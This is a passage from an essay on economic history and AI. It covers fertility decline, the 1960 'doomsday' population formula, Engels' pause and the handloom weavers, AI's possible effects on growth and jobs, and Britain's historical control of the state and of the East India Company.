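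Other scholars emphasise ideas about what a proper family looked like. In 1877 a London court tried Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant for republishing a book on contraception, and the publicity led to sales of well over 100,000 copies. A large research project at Princeton later compared hundreds of European provinces and found that births fell in some that were still poor and rural. The decline often spread among people who shared a language, even when their economic circumstances differed. This counts against a purely economic account, although costs could still explain why people found the new ideas attractive.

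Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, find that fertility has recently fallen most outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling. Rising income therefore can't be the only cause of falling fertility, and a country's families can become as small as Britain's before the country becomes as rich.

The St. Louis Fed's *Declining Birth Rates and Global Population Change* (2026) estimates that if birth rates had not declined since 1960, poor countries would have about 3 billion more people today and rich countries nearly 400 million more.

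### A forecast of infinite population

In November 1960, *Science* published a forecast by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They calculated that if population kept growing as it had over the previous two thousand years, it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their number levels off. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" argued that people are different because they communicate. They can act together like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition should be better at keeping its members alive. Roodman similarly points out that a virus particle can't pass a useful mutation to particles on the other side of the world, but a person can share a useful idea at that distance.

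Let N be the number of people. The forecast assumed that

growth rate of N = a × N^(1/k),

which has the solution

N = K / (T − t)^k,

where t is the present date and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. The three researchers fitted this curve to 24 published estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They got T = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and k = 0.99. The formula is therefore

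N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Because k is almost 1, a population twice as large grows at about twice the rate, a rule Kremer later derived from the spread of ideas. The population also doubles each time half the remaining years pass. About 67 years were left in 1960, so the next doubling was due around 1994, the one after it around 2010, and the next in 2018 or 2019.

The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error is 5.5 years, so nobody could have meant the exact day seriously. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* reports that von Foerster supposedly chose his birthday as a joke.

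For the year 2000, the formula raises the difference between 2026.87 and 2000, which is 26.87, to the power 0.99, giving about 26.0. Dividing 179 billion by 26.0 gives a population of 6.9 billion. The table compares this and four other results with rounded modern estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
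| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years, the world had more people than the formula predicted. The mathematician Brad Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the predicted level in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. By 2020 the formula's prediction was more than three times the actual population.

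### Why it worked for so long and then failed

The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. For 1968 it gives 1.7 percent, well below the actual 2.1, because deaths were falling unusually fast in poor countries and births had barely begun to fall. For 1980 it gives 2.1 percent, but the actual rate had dropped to about 1.8. Growth had fallen below the formula's rate in the 1970s, but earlier growth had put the population ahead of the prediction, so the total stayed close to it until the 1990s. The near-perfect match in 1994 was partly luck, because the actual population was then passing from above the prediction to below it.

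For about twenty years after the cause of the predicted growth had stopped working, the forecast would still have seemed accurate to someone who checked only total population. Anyone who tests a theory of accelerating growth against the size of an economy faces the same problem, and could detect a failure sooner by checking the growth rate.

Population stopped following the formula in the 1970s because families became smaller. Even if couples had gone on having six children each, the forecast would have failed within another thirty years. Human populations have hardly ever grown by more than about 4 percent a year through births alone, because a pregnancy takes nine months and a child takes many years to become a parent. The formula required growth of more than 4 percent a year from about 2002, and more than 14 percent in 2020.

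The forecasters were impressed by how stable their date was. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. They also thought they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their data. That was true of the time span, but the population had to go from under 3 billion to infinity in those last few decades, so nearly all the growth lay outside the range in which anyone had tested the formula. The formula also fails when extended far enough into the past. By their own calculation, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

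Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect the population to become infinite either. They wanted governments to consider a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. They mentioned using legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, and expected the task to be extraordinarily difficult. Women had about 5 children on average in 1950, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), and have about 2.24 now. China used force to lower its birth rate, but in most countries couples chose to have fewer children.

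### Where population is heading

In its 2024 projections, the United Nations expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It gives an 80 percent probability that the peak will come this century, up from about 30 percent in 2013. The UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its main report in October 2026.

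Population keeps growing for decades after families become small, because earlier growth has left so many young people. Suppose a country has twice as many people in their twenties as in their fifties. If each couple has just two children, births will still exceed deaths until the large generation grows old. The UN attributes 79 percent of the expected increase in world population up to 2054 to this effect.

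The peak could arrive much sooner. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect it in 2056. They think the world is probably already below replacement fertility, the level at which each generation just replaces the last, whereas the IMF expects fertility to fall below 2.1 around 2050. The UN has lowered its forecasts over the past decade, which gives some reason to take the earlier date seriously. Both sides expect growth to end, not to return to the acceleration of the 1960s.

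### What broke the feedback between people and ideas

Smaller families broke only the link in Kremer's loop between higher output and more people. People still have ideas, and ideas still raise output, but without that link the loop no longer makes output growth accelerate.

Growth did not collapse when births fell, because countries could get more researchers by educating more of the people they already had. Rising education can replace population growth for a long time, but not forever. The world now has very roughly ten million full-time researchers, or a little over one person in a thousand. That number could rise tenfold without any extra births, and then perhaps tenfold again, but a third tenfold increase would require more people than there are.

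Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if population shrinks for good. Suppose technology improves by 1 percent this year, and its rate of improvement is proportional to population, which shrinks by 1 percent a year. Technology then improves by 0.99 percent next year, about 0.98 percent the year after, and so on. Even over infinite time, all the yearly rates sum to only 100 percent. With compounding, technology approaches a limit of about 2.7 times its current level, whereas von Foerster's loop reached infinity in a finite time.

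The result assumes that the share of people doing research stays the same and that only people can have ideas. AI could make the second assumption false.

### How AI could restore it

In *1960*, Scott Alexander (2019) argued that slower population growth cancelled the singularity and that AI might bring it back. Economies once turned food into people and people into inventions. After the Industrial Revolution, machines made up for some of the missing workers, but they could not do research. AI might let an economy turn money directly into researchers. The SSC Podcast (2019) recording opens with Alexander's warning that the post is very speculative and that most of its good ideas came from Paul Christiano. The post therefore adds little independent support to Christiano's view of long-run growth.

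A small change to Kremer's equation makes the claim more exact:

growth rate of technology = g × (H + s × Y / c)

H is the number of human researchers and g is how much each contributes. Y is world output, s is the share of output that people spend on AI researchers, and c is the yearly cost of running an AI system that does one person's work. H no longer rises with output, but the second term does, so a larger economy would again improve its technology faster.

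Suppose world output is $110 trillion, and companies and governments spend 1 percent of it on AI researchers. If each AI researcher costs $50,000 a year, that pays for 22 million of them, about twice the number of human researchers. If each costs $5 million a year, it pays for only 220,000, too few to make much difference. The strength of the restored loop therefore depends on this cost. Better technology should lower it, which would strengthen the loop.

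The machine version would also be faster. It takes about 25 years to raise and train a human researcher, so even if people responded to higher income by having many more children, the extra researchers would arrive a generation later. Companies can build large data centres in a year or two and run the same software in all of them. The growth of data centres is not subject to the biological limit on population growth of 4 percent a year.

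The strongest argument that AI could restart the acceleration is that it could replace the link that broke, in which a richer economy led to more people and therefore more research. Parents began having fewer children for reasons unrelated to research, whereas companies buy machines they expect to be profitable, and a richer economy can afford more of them. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, calls AI the most plausible channel for another economic explosion if the patterns of long-term history continue. But nobody yet sells an AI system that can do everything a human researcher does, and measurements of AI research in 2026 suggest that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

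### Objections

A million copies of one AI system may not produce as many useful ideas as a million people. In Kremer's equation, each person has a separate chance of having a useful idea. People differ in what they know, where they live and which problems bother them, so they look for ideas in different places. Identical copies are likely to start from the same assumptions and miss the same ideas. Developers can give them different instructions or train several kinds of system, but the millionth copy could still add much less than the first. The 22 million in the example is therefore an upper estimate.

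Hardware and energy set limits too. Every AI researcher needs electricity and chips, which come from a few very expensive factories. If AI research used 10 gigawatts and doubled its use every year, in the ninth year it would need more than the roughly 3,500 gigawatts that the world's power stations now produce on average. More efficient chips and software would delay this, and people can build power stations, but not fast enough to match yearly doubling. But AI research would have grown several hundredfold before reaching the limit. Energy is therefore a good reason to doubt that growth could keep accelerating for long, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could start accelerating.

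Experiments may slow research earlier. Suppose developing a drug takes four years of laboratory work and analysis and six years of trials in patients. If AI eliminated the first part, the project would still take six years. More researchers could run more trials at once, and better predictions could prevent many failures, but neither would make a patient's disease progress faster. Mathematics and much of programming need little such waiting, so the feedback could be strong there while medicine, farming and construction improved at a more familiar pace. Output would then accelerate only to the extent that ideas from the fast fields were useful in the slow ones.

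People might also stop paying for more machine researchers. The forecasters of 1960 focused on the supply of food and space, but population growth fell below their curve because couples wanted fewer children. Similarly, if each additional billion dollars of machine research brought in only $900 million, companies would stop increasing their spending, even if they had plenty of chips and power. Voters might also object to the power stations before the electricity ran out.

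## Who gained from industrialisation, and when

The lesson people most often draw from industrialisation for AI is that workers waited decades to benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen called this wait "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the poverty of workers in England's industrial towns. Historians broadly agree that living standards rose very little until at least the 1810s, but disagree about whether the owners of capital took most of the gains in those years or the gains were small.

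### Engels' pause

According to *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009), output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Real wages did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830. From the late eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, labour's share of national income fell by about ten percentage points, while capital's share roughly doubled. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

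Allen's explanation starts with a shortage of capital. The new methods made workers more productive only if there was investment in machines, buildings, and houses in the growing towns. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2 in 1810, which means that more of one was of little use without more of the other. As technology improved, capital became the scarce input, and its owners' yearly return rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent.

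Higher profits then gradually ended the shortage. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so investment depended on people with property. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6 percent of their profits and landowners 13.8 percent of their rents. In his figures for the 1790s, profits were 24.0 percent of national income and rents were 19.8 percent, so total saving was about 7.4 percent of national income (0.196 × 24.0 + 0.138 × 19.8). By the 1850s profits had risen to 42.1 percent and rents had fallen to 10.5 percent, and the same calculation gives 9.7 percent.

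Around the middle of the nineteenth century, the stock of capital caught up with what the new technology needed, and wages began to rise in line with productivity. On this account, inequality financed the growth that later raised wages, because capitalists invested part of their extra income and this eventually made labour more valuable. Karl Marx had expected technical progress to keep wages down.

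Allen's model used the income shares of about 1770 and 1860 but none from the years between, and it still reproduced the timing of the pause. This is good evidence that the mechanism could have produced the pattern he found. It doesn't show that the pattern is accurate, because that depends on the estimates of output and wages.

### What a wage buys and what it costs

Crafts re-examined those estimates because economists had begun to use the pause as a warning about AI. He found that Allen's own method gives a rise in output per worker of 39 percent between 1780 and 1840, not 46. With newer figures for national output, the gap between output and wages is small for the first fifty years. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose 15.9 percent and real wages rose 11.6 percent. By 1840 the gap had widened, with output per worker 43.9 percent and wages 27.1 percent above their 1770 levels,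 but most of it had closed by 1850.

These are consumption wages, meaning money wages adjusted for the cost of living, so they measure what workers can buy. Employers care more about the product wage, which is the money wage adjusted for the price of what the workers make.

Suppose a spinner earns 10 shillings a week when yarn costs 1 shilling a pound and bread costs 1 shilling a loaf. The price of yarn then halves, while her pay and the price of bread stay the same. She can still buy ten loaves, so her consumption wage has not changed. But her employer now has to sell 20 pounds of yarn, rather than 10, to pay her, so her product wage has doubled. If she now spins twice as much, the people who buy yarn have gained, and her employer has not gained at her expense.

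In Britain, cotton goods became much cheaper relative to food, on which workers spent most of their money. Many of the cotton buyers were abroad. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by about 44 percent between 1801 and 1840, so foreign customers received a good part of the benefit of British machinery.

Consumption wages are the right measure of living standards, but the division of national income depends on product wages. Labour's share equals the product wage divided by output per worker. Crafts could therefore start from the share in one year and calculate it for any other:

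labour share in year t = labour share in 1800 × (product wage in t ÷ product wage in 1800) ÷ (output per worker in t ÷ output per worker in 1800)

He took labour's share in 1800 to be 55.8 percent. Between 1800 and 1840, his index of the product wage rose from 104.2 to 139.8, a factor of 1.342, and output per worker rose from 113.8 to 143.9, a factor of 1.265. Labour's share in 1840 was therefore 55.8 × 1.342 ÷ 1.265, or 59.2 percent. The consumption wage, which is calculated with a different price index, rose only from 109.3 to 127.1, and using it instead of the product wage gives a share of about 51 percent, a clear fall instead of a small rise.

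The table compares the two men's estimates, as percentages of national income. The rest went to landowners.

| Year | Labour (Crafts) | Labour (Allen) | Capital (Crafts) | Capital (Allen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 61.0 | 56.5 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| 1800 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| 1820 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 25.2 | 35.9 |
| 1840 | 59.2 | 49.0 | 28.3 | 38.5 |
| 1860 | 60.2 | 44.4 | 31.3 | 47.1 |

Capital gained in both sets of figures, but in the revised set it gained at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 21.8 percent in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860. Crafts calls this a redistribution from the old rich to the new rich. Labour's share did fall between 1770 and 1800, but steam engines contributed almost nothing to growth in those years.

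Allen anticipated part of this objection. He repeated his calculation in current prices, which avoids the choice of price index, and still found that labour's share fell, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. But he had to use older figures for national income. His later research also supports the revision. It uses social tables, in which writers of the period estimated the number and income of families in each class, and puts labour's share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846.

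The revision is therefore probably right about labour's share, although nobody has measured profits directly for the whole economy. Both men calculated profits by subtracting wages and rents from national income, so if they underestimated wages, they overestimated profits by the same amount. Crafts's work is also consistent with much of the original complaint, because a rise of 11.6 percent in fifty years is about 0.2 percent a year, which few workers would have noticed.

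### More optimistic estimates of wages

Other historians think wages rose considerably faster. The table gives the four estimates Crafts reports of how much real wages rose between 1780 and 1840.

| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12 percent |
| Allen, using Feinstein's money wages and his own price index | 18 percent |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35 percent |
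| Gregory Clark | 46.5 percent |

Output per worker rose by about 38 percent over the same years. Wages lagged far behind output, almost kept up with it, or overtook it, depending on the wage series.

Clark's result comes largely from a price index in which the cost of living rose less than in Feinstein's. Allen accepts some of Clark's prices as improvements and rejects others. He says an index combining the best of Clark's and Feinstein's prices is much closer to Feinstein's. He also reran his model with Clark's wages and still found a pause, though a milder one.

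In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) question a more basic step, the conversion of daily pay into yearly income. Most wage series use daily rates, and historians have usually assumed that people worked 250 days a year. Humphries and Weisdorf instead collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year. Many of these men also received board and lodging, so the researchers added the cost of a standard basket of food, clothing, fuel and rent.

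Yearly incomes calculated in this way grew from about 1600 and stayed much closer to output per head, which leaves a smaller gap to be explained by profits. Labour's share still fell to a low of just under 60 percent during early industrialisation, then recovered to about 65 percent. Humphries and Weisdorf conclude that their evidence supports a "more nuanced" version of Engels' pause.

The higher incomes partly reflect more work. Humphries and Weisdorf compare yearly pay with daily pay and infer that the working year grew from fewer than 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Someone who worked 320 days instead of 250 at the same daily rate would earn 28 percent more in a year. They say that workers probably made their gains by working longer years. Their series may be the best guide to what families could buy, but it therefore overstates how much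 better off people were.

The method also assumes that men could move freely between yearly and daily jobs, so that both kinds of work paid about the same over a year. It uses farm workers and servants to represent all unskilled men, and can't show what happened to particular trades.

### Why wages rose so slowly

Marx thought labour-saving machines kept wages low, while Malthus blamed population growth. Allen tested both explanations by changing his model. When he held technical progress at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not rise. When he kept the technical progress but removed population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared, because there were fewer extra workers to equip and house.

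But population growth alone can't be the explanation, because it continued at much the same pace after 1860 and wages rose anyway. In Allen's account, population growth held wages down only while capital was scarce.

Crafts gives population more weight. He estimates that Britain's population growth would once have cut wages by about a quarter, assuming that each 1 percent increase in population lowered wages by about 0.7 percent. Wages instead rose by 11.6 percent by 1820, which left them almost 50 percent higher than the old relationship would have predicted, so by that standard slow wage growth was an achievement.

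Machines that replaced workers are the cause most obviously relevant to AI. They can raise output per worker while making an additional worker less valuable. Suppose ten people weave 100 yards of cloth a day by hand. The owner then buys machines that make 150 yards a day and need only two people to run them. Output per worker rises from 10 yards to 75, but a third worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one. Wages depend on what an additional worker would add, so output per worker can rise without raising wages.

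This explains why some trades collapsed, but it explains the slow growth of average wages less well, because few industries had such machines before 1830.

War and food prices affected nearly everyone. Britain was at war with France for most of 1793 to 1815, several harvests failed, and the Corn Laws restricted imports of cheap grain until 1846. Allen left these events out of his model and suggested they might have been incidental because the model fitted well without them, but a model can fit well even if it omits a real cause. Food also has a larger role in the revised figures. Crafts used the same money wages for both series, so the difference between them comes entirely from prices. Consumption wages grew more slowly after 1800 because the things workers bought rose in price relative to the things Britain made.

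These causes probably reinforced one another. A larger population needed more food as well as more houses and tools, and a war that raised the price of bread also used up money that people could have invested. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of each cause, so it would be wrong to treat the length of the pause as the time workers normally wait to benefit from a new technology.

### The handloom weavers

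The dispute about averages matters much less for the handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home. Every series shows that their earnings collapsed.

Machines at first made handloom weavers prosperous. In the early 1700s, it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. By about 1795, it took 300. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand, so manufacturers competed for weavers. By some accounts, a weaver in the 1780s and 1790s could earn 40 shillings in a four-day week.

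Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that this golden age helped bring about its own end. The more weavers earned, the more money a machine could save by replacing them. Inventors could therefore sell even quite inefficient power looms, which would not have been worth developing if weavers had earned less.

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how handloom weavers' earnings fell. In 1806 they earned about 240 pence (20 shillings) a week, twice as much as workers in cotton factories. By 1820 they earned 99 pence and by 1830 only 75. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much food a weaver's weekly earnings could buy. Averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, the amount fell from 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

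Power looms can't have been the only reason pay fell, because the fall began too early. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 of them, or one for every ninety handloom weavers, and the first models were hardly faster than a handloom. Yet by 1815 average pay across the cotton industry was a quarter lower than in 1806. Meanwhile, the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so people with few other options kept entering the trade and competing for orders.

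Power looms made recovery impossible for the handloom weavers. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms. The new factories offered the weavers little work, since they employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820 and preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Some weavers also refused to give up setting their own hours and submit to factory discipline. More than 200,000 people still worked at handlooms in the early 1830s, but only 43,000 did by 1850.

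At their peak, handloom weavers made up only about 4 percent of British workers, so the national average could rise slowly while they became destitute. Many farm labourers lost their winter earnings to threshing machines and rioted from 1830 to 1832. Northern farm workers did better than southern ones between 1770 and 1860. Crafts notes that the lower middle class, which included clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846.

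### What carries over to AI

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, used the Industrial Revolution as a warning about AI in his 2019 book *The Technology Trap*. As Crafts summarises it, Frey says that British industrialists took nearly all the gains, and that profits doubled as a share of income while wages stagnated. Frey compares the 46 percent rise in output per worker with the 12 percent rise in wages, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. In the revised figures for 1770 to 1840, the ratio is 1.6 to 1. Frey's warning is still reasonable for particular occupations, but the revised figures do not support it for workers as a whole.

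Acemoglu and Johnson rely less on the national average and use the weavers to show that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. They point out that the economist David Ricardo came to the same conclusion. In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind, and wrote in a letter that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do all the work. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, though nobody has found a record of what changed his mind.

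In their view, workers share in the gains from new machines only when the technology creates new tasks for people as well as taking over old ones, and when workers have enough power to claim part of the proceeds. They think British workers had few new tasks and little power before about 1850. Railways and heavy industry then created new kinds of work, and workers gained the vote and the right to bargain together.

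The growth of the lower middle class suggests that new tasks appeared earlier than this, even if few of them went to weavers. The role of power is also hard to isolate, because trade unions, wider voting rights, new jobs and the larger capital stock that Allen describes all arrived within a few decades of one another. Any of them could have raised wages after 1850, and the British record does not show which mattered most.

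Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that the effect of AI on workers depends partly on what people choose to build. AI could give workers better information for solving problems, or it could replace them and help managers watch those who remain. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, names teaching and health care as fields where AI could increase the need for staff. If software could design a separate course of study for each pupil, a school might want more teachers to guide pupils through these courses. But the school would have to pay those teachers, and it might prefer a cheaper system that taught pupils without them. Developers who want to help workers may therefore achieve little if replacing people is more profitable.

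Only some of the causes of the original pause apply to AI. War and high food prices had nothing to do with the machines, and population is now growing slowly or shrinking in most rich countries. The shortage of capital has a closer parallel, because AI companies are short of chips and data centres, and the firms that supply them earn high profits. But investment eventually helped British workers because the new equipment needed people to run it. If AI equipment could run without people, more investment would increase the competition workers face, which is the reversal Korinek fears. The British pause might then be a poor guide, because a pause caused by AI might not end.

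The weavers are a better precedent because their case depends on fewer special circumstances. A machine took over their main task, and they had few other jobs to go to. Both could happen to people in a particular occupation today, whatever happens to average wages. Programmers, for example, may have a golden age like the weavers' if AI makes them more productive and raises demand for them for a time, but their high pay also gives AI companies a strong reason to automate the rest of the job.

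### Jobs and pay so far

In a report on fears of mass unemployment, Mint says that employment in rich countries is close to its highest level ever. It also says that technical progress has never reduced overall demand for labour in modern history, and that economic historians now play down the size of Engels' pause. This is a fair description of workers on average, but overall demand for labour was also growing in 1830, and that did not help weavers. Mint also reports a shortage of openings for college graduates, especially programmers.

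The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of Americans. They ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks it could do. Since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. There was no such decline among older workers in the same occupations. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly used AI to do the work for them, and were small or absent where they used it as an aid.

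Critics doubted that AI was responsible. The decline began around the time of ChatGPT's release, before many firms were making serious use of such tools. Interest rates had also just risen sharply, and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. The three economists compared workers within the same firm, which rules out a downturn that affects all of a firm's employees equally, but firms might still have responded to higher interest rates by hiring fewer beginners in software. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale also found that the mix of occupations across the American workforce was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet were spreading.

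Both findings could be true, since people in their early twenties in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. AI explains the pattern by age and type of use better than interest rates do, but interest rates better explain the timing. If AI is the cause, the gap should keep widening as firms use AI more, even when interest rates are low and technology companies are hiring again.

The distinction between the two kinds of real wage also matters for recent American figures. Official statisticians adjust pay for consumer prices but adjust output for the prices of what businesses sell, so part of the gap between pay and productivity may come from the difference between these prices, as it did in Britain. This difference does not affect the fall in labour's share, which began long before chatbots, because the share compares pay with output before either is adjusted for prices.

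In the Stanford study, fewer young workers had jobs, but their pay had barely changed. The number of handloom weavers, by contrast, held up for years while their pay collapsed. Weavers were paid by the piece and could keep working at almost any rate, whereas a modern firm that needs fewer beginners usually stops hiring rather than cutting salaries. Looking for a new Engels' pause only in wages could therefore miss the people who never got a first job.

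## How people came to govern states and corporations

Runciman argues that states and corporations are the closest thing people have had to powerful artificial agents. In many countries people can now vote out a government, sue a company or break up a monopoly, which gives some reason to think that societies could also learn to govern AI. But gaining this control took well over a century in Britain, where the process is easiest to follow, and people often gained it because the state or the company needed something from them. How reassuring the record is depends largely on whether AI systems and their owners will need people in the same way.

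### A state built for war

In the 1680s, James II's government took only 3 to 4 percent of England's national income in taxes, according to O'Brien's *Fiscal Exceptionalism* (2001). Its debt was about £2 million, roughly what it spent on the army and navy each year. Shortly after the Battle of Waterloo in 1815, the national debt was 2.7 times national income. Peacetime taxes were fifteen times as high as under James II, while national output had only about tripled. If both increases already account for inflation, the share of income going to taxes rose about fivefold, to between 15 and 20 percent.

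The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the British government's official economic forecasts, gives lower figures in *300 years of UK public finance data*. The table combines these estimates with one from a Liberty Fund (2016) discussion.

| Period | Taxes as a share of national income or GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1680s | 3–4 percent | O'Brien |
| Eighteenth-century average | 8 percent | OBR |
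| End of the eighteenth century | about 16 percent | Liberty Fund |
| Soon after 1815 | 12 percent | OBR |
| End of the nineteenth century | 7 percent | OBR |
| 1917–18 | 20 percent | OBR |
| Second World War | 39 percent | OBR |
| 2022–23 | 36 percent | OBR |

The OBR puts the debt after Waterloo at about 1.8 times GDP. Its debt and tax figures are both lower than O'Brien's by roughly the same proportion, so the two sources probably differ mainly in their estimates of the size of the economy. In both, the state grew much faster than the country's output.

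War explains most of that growth. O'Brien says that governments spent an overwhelming share of the taxes raised between 1688 and 1815 on the military. Industrial growth contributed less. *The Triumph and Denouement of the British Fiscal State* (O'Brien, 2007) traces the extra taxes that Britain collected during its wars with France from 1793 to 1815. Higher rates on existing taxes brought in 55 percent of the money, and new taxes, mainly the first income tax, brought in 36 percent. Only 9 percent came from growth in the quantity or value of what the government already taxed.

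Nobody designed the early modern state to serve its population. *The Formation of a Mercantilist State* (O'Brien, 2006) describes its rulers as caring far more about survival, territory and order than about prosperity. They needed money and soldiers, so they had to bargain with aristocrats, churches and towns.

Those bargains gave power to people who could refuse to pay. Landowners and merchants controlled the assessment of the land tax in their own counties and hid their true incomes from the government. They accepted an income tax in 1799 because they feared a French invasion. In 1816, after the war had ended, the cabinet could not find a majority to keep the tax.

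Poorer people also paid taxes but had no such control. In the century after 1713, about three-quarters of tax revenue came from taxes on trade and spending, including duties on beer, salt and soap. A labourer paid the beer duty as part of the price of a pint, so he could not easily withhold it, and he usually had no vote. A state can therefore depend on people's money for a long time without giving them any say.

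### From chartered to registered companies

Before 1844, a large company usually needed a royal charter, which let it own property and sue in its own name, and often gave it a monopoly. A charter could expire, and the company then had to return to the government to renew it.

The 1844 act replaced this permission with registration. In return, companies had to appoint auditors and file accounts. Shareholders remained liable for everything their company owed until Parliament passed the Limited Liability Act of 1855. Suppose someone had paid £100 for shares in a company that failed owing £50,000 more than it owned. Before 1855, its creditors could pursue him for his house and savings, but under limited liability he lost only the £100.

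Limited liability helped companies raise money from strangers, but it also moved some of the risk to suppliers, workers and others whom a failed company could not pay. Control over companies did not grow steadily. In 1856 Parliament made companies easier to create by letting any seven people form a limited company, and it dropped the compulsory audits and accounts. It did not make audits compulsory again for all companies until 1900, so for more than forty years companies had to disclose less than they had in 1844.

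Laws against monopoly took even longer. The US Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. In 1911, the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, which John D. Rockefeller had founded 41 years earlier. Britain had no general competition law until 1948.

### The East India Company

The East India Company is the most extreme case of a corporation that outgrew its government's control. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. It kept soldiers to guard its trading posts, and in the 1750s and 1760s its army defeated the rulers of Bengal and their allies. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and its neighbouring provinces, and so a company answerable to shareholders in London came to govern more than 20 million people.

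The Company treated Bengal as a source of income. Famine struck in 1769 and 1770. Contemporaries thought a third of the population died, though modern estimates are often lower. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor, reported in 1772 that the Company had still collected more revenue in 1771 than before the famine.

Parliament intervened only when the Company ran out of money. Its directors had raised the dividend to 12.5 percent while its military costs were growing, and after a financial crisis in 1772 it could not pay its debts. The government had come to rely on the Company for £400,000 a year and large customs duties on tea, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. In 1773 the government lent the Company £1.4 million, and Parliament limited its dividends and passed the Regulating Act. The Act created a governor-general and council for Bengal and a supreme court in Calcutta,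 and required the directors to show ministers their letters from India about revenue and war.

The first attempt at control worked badly. Hastings, now governor-general, spent years fighting a hostile majority on his council, and a letter to London could take six months. In 1784 Parliament set up a Board of Control through which ministers could direct the Company's policy. The Company's charter came up for renewal every twenty years. Ministers used the renewals to end its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its commercial business in 1833.

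Even so, the Company kept conquering territory. The historian William Dalrymple puts its army at about 200,000 men in 1803, twice the size of the British army. Most were Indian, and in 1857 most of the Indian regiments in its Bengal army mutinied or had to be disarmed. British forces put down the rebellion with great violence. In 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown.

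The East India Company had ruled for eight years before Parliament passed the first serious law to regulate it, 19 before ministers could supervise it effectively, and 93 before it lost power. Parliament had leverage because the Company needed a loan, a charter and naval protection. Indians gained very little from any of these changes. They had no vote in 1773 or in 1858, and India did not become independent until 1947. Shareholders did much better, because an arrangement made in 1833 gave them dividends of 10.5 percent, paid from Indian taxes, until 1874.

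The British government brought a dangerous corporation under control, but the people the corporation had ruled remained under foreign rule. A company that develops very powerful AI might similarly come under its home government's control without becoming accountable to everyone its systems affect.

### Factory acts, unions and the vote

Ordinary people in Britain gained control over employers and the state in small steps. An act of 1802 set a twelve-hour limit on the working day of orphans and other poor children apprenticed to cotton mills, but relied on unpaid visitors to enforce it. In 1819 Parliament banned cotton mills from hiring children under nine, again without professional inspectors.

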